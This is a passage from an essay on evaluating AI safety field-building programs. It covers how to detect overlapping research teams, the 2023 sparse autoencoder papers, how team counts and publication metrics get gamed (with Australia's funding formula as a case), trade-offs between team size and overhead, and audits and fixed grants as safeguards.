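This is practical to run on hundreds of agendas, but similar wording can be misleading. If the software compared only the assumptions listed for steering and inoculation prompting, it would report a perfect match between two different techniques. It could also fail to match two teams that use the same technique under different names.

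Shared citations avoid some of the problems with wording. An evaluator can divide the number of references that two papers share by the number of distinct references across the two. If each paper cites 40 works and they have 20 in common, the result is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. However, rivals who disagree may still cite the same literature, and a new team may have no references to compare. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that historians find duplicated successes much more easily than duplicated failures. A database of papers will therefore underestimate how much work teams repeat.

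The most useful method is probably to ask researchers who else would do the work, how soon, and with what chance of success. If a new team has a 20% chance of solving a problem and an independent rival has a 50% chance of solving it in the same period, the new team raises the chance that at least one of them succeeds by 10 percentage points. Any time it saves is an added benefit. Researchers at companies can sometimes answer without revealing secrets, for example by saying a project has a 70% chance of being redundant. But founders have a reason to deny having competitors, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate how close they are, so a program should ask several people separately.

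A program with 20 teams has 190 pairs to compare. It could use software to pick out the 15 or so most similar pairs, then ask specialists what assumption each pair shares and whether both teams would fail if it were false. The interviews should also cover teams outside the program, since these are often the more serious competitors.

### The sparse autoencoder papers of 2023

In 2023 two groups published similar results on sparse autoencoders less than three weeks apart. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already made the basic idea public in an interim report in December 2022.

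On September 15, 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, including Sharkey, released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They studied two small open models from the Pythia family. The features they found were easier for another AI model to explain than features from several older methods. They also changed the features inside a model to see which ones affected its answers on a simple grammatical task.

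On October 4 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a much simpler model, with a single layer, but in far more detail. They separated the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In blind ratings, people found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. They also found similar features in a second model trained from different random starting values.

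Cunningham and colleagues brought the main finding forward by 19 days, but the second paper was still valuable as confirmation. The groups used different models and looked at different parts of them, which made it less likely that either result came from a quirk of one experiment. The papers also had different strengths, since one tested how features affected a model's behavior on a specific task and the other examined individual features closely.

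Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind soon set out to replicate Anthropic's result. He reproduced the core of it, released the code, and also reported a large group of rarely active features that pointed in almost the same direction and had no clear meaning.

None of this work settled whether such features would help make AI safer, which the groups all assumed. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to much larger commercial models. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a far simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar settings, and gave the approach a lower priority. AxBench also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering models.

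Researchers still use sparse autoencoders to explore what models have learned, and some are trying to make the features more stable. But by 2025 so many teams were refining the method that one more refinement probably added little. A comparison with simple alternatives was more valuable because it could show every team where the method wasn't worth using.

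## What happens when the number of teams becomes a target

A program's team count rises by one whether the new team runs a badly needed comparison or is the tenth to refine the same method. This does limited harm when people use the count only to describe what the program has done. But if funders reward a higher count, programs have a reason to raise it in ways that don't make AI any safer.

### Goodhart, Campbell and divided attention

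The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. People usually quote a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, also covers damage to the work itself. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should track. Soviet factories made the heaviest products they could, such as large nails, when planners set targets by weight, and the easiest products, such as small nails, when planners set targets by number.

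Relabeling one team as two makes a program's team count less informative but doesn't change the researchers' work. If the program hurries people into founding teams before their plans are ready, the count becomes less informative and the research also gets worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled someone who divides limited attention among several tasks. In their model, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others, so unmeasured tasks can suffer even if nobody cheats.

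Suppose a program has 1,000 hours of mentoring to give. A team that gets 50 hours can win funding and is worth 1 unit on average. If a team gets 200 hours, the program can also test its agenda, look for overlap and talk the founders out of their weaker ideas, which raises the team's value to 6 units. The program can therefore produce twenty teams worth 20 units in total or five teams worth 30. A funder that pays $50,000 per team would pay $1 million for the twenty but only $250,000 for the more valuable five.

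Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance. With a fixed grant, the program in the example loses no money by choosing the five teams. The result assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems likely for people who chose to work in AI safety. But a fixed grant doesn't protect the funder from a program that is bad at its job.

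### What a program paid per team might do

A program paid per team could split six researchers into two teams of three. It could launch a team after one promising experiment instead of waiting for a second. It could also favor agendas that extend a known method, because these can attract funding within months, while an unfamiliar idea may need a year of preparation. Agendas that extend a known method are also the most likely to overlap with existing work.

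The target could also change who is admitted. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. A fellowship could likewise favor applicants who were about to found a team anyway. This would be hard to spot, because the teams might be excellent even though the program had added little.

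These are all predictions. Nobody seems to have documented an AI safety program that split a team or launched one early to raise its count, and funders don't appear to pay by the team. But programs do use counts of founders and organizations to attract applicants and donors, and they define those terms differently. If donors prefer programs with higher counts, those programs are in effect paid by the team, though less predictably. Constellation says it doesn't expect every Astra fellow to start something new, which is some evidence that it isn't maximizing the number.

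In a forum discussion about building the AI safety field, one commenter objected to "increased contributors" as a goal. The commenter argued that field-building accidentally becomes harmful when it chases such a number without a good account of how the new people will reduce risk. The commenter suspected that many self-described safety researchers would be happy to advance AI capabilities. The person proposing the goal had also included better contributions and coordination. That person suggested surveying credible experts about which agendas they supported, and the commenter asked who would choose those experts.

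The objection rests on a guess about researchers' views rather than a documented case, but it describes a worse outcome than waste. If the average newcomer does slight harm, doubling the number of newcomers doubles the harm, even though the program would appear to have had its best year. This would be true even if the field were short of founders, because the shortage would be of good ones.

### Australia's payments for publications

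The closest thing to an experiment took place in Australian universities. They began reporting their publications to a central collection in 1993, and the government added publication counts to its research funding formula in 1995. An article in any peer-reviewed journal earned the same amount, regardless of its quality. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004), Linda Butler calculated that each article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996, A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002.

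Butler sorted the journals in a large science index into quarters by how often their papers were cited, then tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

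The universities' share rose in every quartile of journals, but most in the journals that were probably easiest to get into. Butler considered several other explanations. Staff numbers had grown no faster than before, and new universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Hospitals, government agencies and the national science agency, none of which the formula covered, had no similar turning point, although a general change in Australian science would probably have affected them too.

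In an earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of papers in the index had risen by 25% in a decade, while its rank in citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 OECD countries. She concluded that universities were publishing more because of a growing culture of evaluation, and that the impact of their work had declined.

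Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with more years of data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and rejected her conclusion. They found that Australia's share of the world's research and the quality of its research both rose after the policy began. They argued that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

The dates support part of their criticism. Australia had already fallen to tenth by 1993, two years before publication counts entered the formula. According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications*, Butler replied that universities knew about the changes and had responded long before they took effect. That is plausible for the later rise in output, but papers take time to write and collect citations, so universities would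 have had to react very early to cause the whole fall. Butler also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal was necessarily poor research, and pointed out that Australian output in high-impact journals had grown too, though more slowly.

We can't tell from the journal data alone whether quality fell. Suppose a university publishes 50 papers in leading journals, with 10 citations each, and 10 papers in minor journals, with one each. If its output rises by 28% in the leading journals and doubles in the minor ones, its total citations rise from 510 to 660, but the average falls from 8.5 to 7.9. The extra minor papers lower the average without making the papers in leading journals any worse. The average could instead rise if papers in both groups attracted more citations than before.

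Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to explain how the two analyses had reached opposite conclusions. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, report that he thought van den Besselaar and colleagues had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker's own data, on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021, give each side some support. Publication output tended to be higher where papers were cited more relative to their field, but lower where more papers appeared in top-ranked journals. These are associations, so they don't show what paying for publications would do.

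Norway tried to avoid Australia's problem by giving extra points for publications in leading outlets, which could account for only about a fifth of a field's publications worldwide (Schneider, *Publications or Citations*, 2015). Norway's international output then rose considerably, but its citation impact rose very little. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared the two countries' systems and argued that Norway's had worked better. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) that the article's own evidence contradicted this, so the dispute now covers Norway as well.

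Something similar happened with conference papers in Indonesia. Government guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources but, until recently, didn't distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker and easier to publish. Purnell found that conference papers then grew to a far larger share of Indonesian output than is normal worldwide, which happened in no other Southeast Asian country. Purnell considered the guidelines the most likely cause, although the study couldn't rule out every other explanation.

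There is fairly good evidence that researchers produce more of whatever their institutions get credit for, but much weaker evidence that quality falls. A funder that paid per team should expect more teams, but Australia's experience doesn't show how much worse they would be. Founding a team also differs from writing a minor paper, which costs a university fairly little because it already employs the researchers. Every new organization needs its own management.

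### Three large teams or twelve small ones

Suppose a funder has $6 million, and each team needs $0.3 million for management, accounting, legal work and an office. With n teams, the amount left for research, in millions of dollars, is:

research money = 6 − 0.3n

| Teams | Left for research | Research money per team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| 3 | $5.1 million | $1.7 million |
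| 6 | $4.2 million | $0.7 million |
| 12 | $2.4 million | $0.2 million |
| 20 | nothing | nothing |

A program paid per team would prefer twelve teams to three, although the twelve have less than half as much money for research. They could still achieve more if a team's first few hundred thousand dollars are the most productive. To model this, let each team's output be its research budget raised to the power α, where a lower α means that extra money helps less:

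total output = n × ((6 − 0.3n) ÷ n)^α

If α is 0.5, a team needs four times the research budget to double its output. Three teams then produce 3.9 units in total, while twelve produce 5.4. If α is 0.8, three teams produce 4.6 and twelve produce 3.3. The two options produce the same amount when α is about 0.65, which means that doubling a team's research budget raises its output by 57%. At higher values of α, three teams produce more. Total output is highest with 20 × (1 − α) teams, which is ten when α is 0.5 and four when it is 0.8.

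The formula adds up the teams' results as separate benefits. If all twelve teams rely on the same premise, the case for having so many is weaker than the formula implies.

Research on grant size suggests that extra money does become less productive. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) found that Canadian university researchers with larger grants had only somewhat more scientific impact, and so less impact per dollar. They favored giving money to more people. But Canadian universities paid these researchers' salaries and much of their overhead. An independent AI safety team has to pay those costs from its grants, so the Canadian results largely leave out the $0.3 million that makes small teams expensive.

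Small groups may also produce a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured whether later work cited a paper without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests that the paper had started a new direction:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

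Here A is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and C the number that cite only its sources. A paper with A = 10, B = 5 and C = 5 scores 0.25. Small teams tended to score higher, and large teams more often developed existing ideas.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argued that longer reference lists lower the disruption index even if research hasn't become less original. They found that the relationship between the index and team size was very small and reversed for papers with eight or more authors.

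Even if the original finding is right, it concerns the number of authors on a paper, not the size of their employer. An organization of 60 people can let three of them pursue an odd idea while all 60 share one accountant. The finding therefore supports giving small groups freedom more than it supports making each one a separate organization.

### Larger grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving has recently been giving more money to each of its strongest grantees. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Besides Resolution's $160 million, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch's grant is more than double what Epoch received from the funder in the previous four years.

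This is only weak evidence that large teams use money better. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking. One grant of $160 million presumably takes far less of that time than 160 grants of $1 million, so large grants could make sense for the funder even if small teams got more done per dollar. The funder still wants new organizations. Its Project Tailwind looks for potential founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Twelve days after a first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to establish an institute.

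The amount a funder gives away can become a target too. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. It calls such figures a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding, and says it puts impact ahead of the amount given when the two conflict. But the total would also rise if the funder lowered its standards or its grantees paid higher salaries.

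About a third of Resolution's grant, $52 million, depends on what Resolution calls "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". So it isn't a simple payment per recruit, and Resolution's announcement gives no hiring target. Making some of the money conditional is reasonable, because an organization that can't find suitable researchers doesn't need money for their salaries, but this condition could still create the wrong incentive.

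If a funder measured hiring success by headcount alone, one unsuitable recruit could unlock millions of dollars, which would be worth far more to an organization than the recruit's research. The funder could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on the skills the organization needs and having an outsider check a sample of the hires. Claims about computing needs require a similar check, since most research teams could find some use for more computing power.

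### Other measures can be gamed too

If a better measure replaced the count, programs and teams would have a reason to inflate that measure instead. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, argues that research quality can't be observed directly, so evaluators have to rely on indicators. Using an indicator to make decisions changes people's behavior, so a valid indicator may stop being valid.

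| Measure | A cheap way to raise it | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | Split a group or launch it early | Ask what each team can do that the original group couldn't |
| Panel score | Promise experiments the team can't afford | Ask for a budget, then score the results separately |
| Citations | Cite the team's own earlier papers | Exclude self-citations and read a sample of the rest |
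| Funder's grade | Set easy goals and report the successes | Record the goals at the start and review every grant |

Teams can more easily exploit a panel's preferences as they learn what those are. Founders can describe an existing method in new terms if reviewers reward novelty, or collect letters from companies with no firm plans to use the work if reviewers reward a clear path to adoption. AI models make it easy to rewrite a proposal for each panel, so good presentation will probably become a weaker sign that a team has thought carefully about its agenda.

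Citations are harder to raise than publication counts because other researchers provide most of them. Schneider notes that this can be a drawback when funding is meant to encourage universities to improve, and expects that paying for citations would mostly favor institutions that are already ahead. Teams can still easily cite themselves. If a team has ten papers with nine citations each, its h-index is 9. If its next paper cites all ten, its h-index rises to 10 without a new citation from anyone else. Gareev and Peker report concerns that citation-based funding encourages self-citation, but note that some databases can exclude it.

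An h-index can also keep rising after a researcher has stopped working, as Gunnar Sivertsen (2017) points out in *Bibliometrics in PRFS*, a report for the European Commission. He advises against using it in funding formulas, partly because it could harm early-career researchers. He also warns that judging papers by their journals' average citations encourages gaming and is a poor way to assess any single paper. An AI safety program would make a similar mistake if it gave every team on a popular agenda the same credit.

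Teams and funders can both game the grades that funders give. A team can set goals that it has nearly reached, and a funder can grade its own choices generously. Later funding, which Manifund used in valuing its early grant to Timaeus, is especially tempting to game because a funder can help its grantees raise money without improving their research. A grantee that expects its next grant to depend on a good report also has less reason to admit that an experiment failed, although that may be what other teams most need to know.

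### Comparing safeguards

Using several measures helps most when a program can't easily raise them all in the same way. The numbers of teams, staff and papers all tend to rise as a program grows, so adding them together is little better than using one. Pairing the number of teams with an outside review of their agendas is more useful, because splitting a team would raise the count without improving its agenda. In theory, a funder with enough suitable measures can remove the distortion completely. But in AI safety, nobody has a direct measure of how much risk a team has removed, and risk reduction is the goal most likely to be neglected.

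Norway's system of extra points is another way to combine quantity with quality. A funder could copy it by counting a team with an outstanding agenda as two or three ordinary teams. But someone would have to decide which agendas were outstanding, and panels are least reliable when judging the strongest agendas. The extra credit would also give people a reason to lobby over those decisions.

Random audits are good at catching false claims. Around 1970, a school system in Texarkana experimented with paying contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. A funder could similarly visit a random sample of the teams a program reports and check that each has its own agenda and staff.

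Audits need consequences to work. Suppose a program gains $50,000 for each team it reports, and the funder audits 10% of them. The program would gain an average of $45,000 (0.9 × $50,000) from each false team it reports, so the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed $450,000 to deter it. A small nonprofit might not survive that. The funder could instead apply the audit's result to the whole payment. If two of ten randomly chosen teams don't qualify, it would pay for only 80% of the teams reported. On average, the program would then gain nothing from false reports, although small samples would make individual payments rather erratic.

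An audit can't catch behavior that follows the rules. Australia had outside auditors check universities' publication lists, and after a sample audit it cut the eligible publication types from 22 to four. A genuine article in a minor peer-reviewed journal still passed. Similarly, if one team split into two with separate offices and slightly different plans, both would pass an audit.

Separating grades from pay addresses the incentive itself. In *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research organizations*, Sivertsen (2023) describes the paradox that linking an assessment to money can make it less valid and therefore less useful. He suggests that such systems may achieve more if they affect funding and reputation less. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage.

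*Higher Education at the Crossroads*, Butler's 2002 submission to an Australian government review, compares two universities with broadly similar research interests that changed their policies in the late 1980s. One distributed a significant share of its research money by a formula that included publication counts. The other used such counts to distribute a share only a quarter as large, and put extra money into chosen fields and promising young researchers. The citation impact of the journals the second university published in improved markedly in the 1990s, while the first university's fell and only partly recovered.

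The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two universities. The one that improved started from a very low level, and the other's decline began in 1985, before its policy changed. The improvement may also have come from better hiring rather than from avoiding a formula.

A funder also can't ignore quality when it decides whom to support. It could give programs fixed three-year grants, use yearly grades to help them improve, and run a separate review before renewing. Teams would still worry that a bad yearly grade would influence the renewal, so the funder would need to say in advance what information the reviewers would see. Keeping the yearly grades private would reduce the pressure further, but donors and applicants would learn less. Publishing totals without naming teams is a reasonable compromise for a large program, though it wouldn't hide much in a program with only three teams.

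Even a small payment can have a large effect if managers pass it on to their staff. In Australia the whole formula initially covered only about 5% of universities' operating grants, and publications were a small part of it. But Butler reported that many universities used the same formula to divide the money among faculties, departments and even individual researchers. A funder that has never paid for a team could still ask how a program sets goals for its mentors and managers, whose bonuses or promotions might depend on the number of teams they launch.
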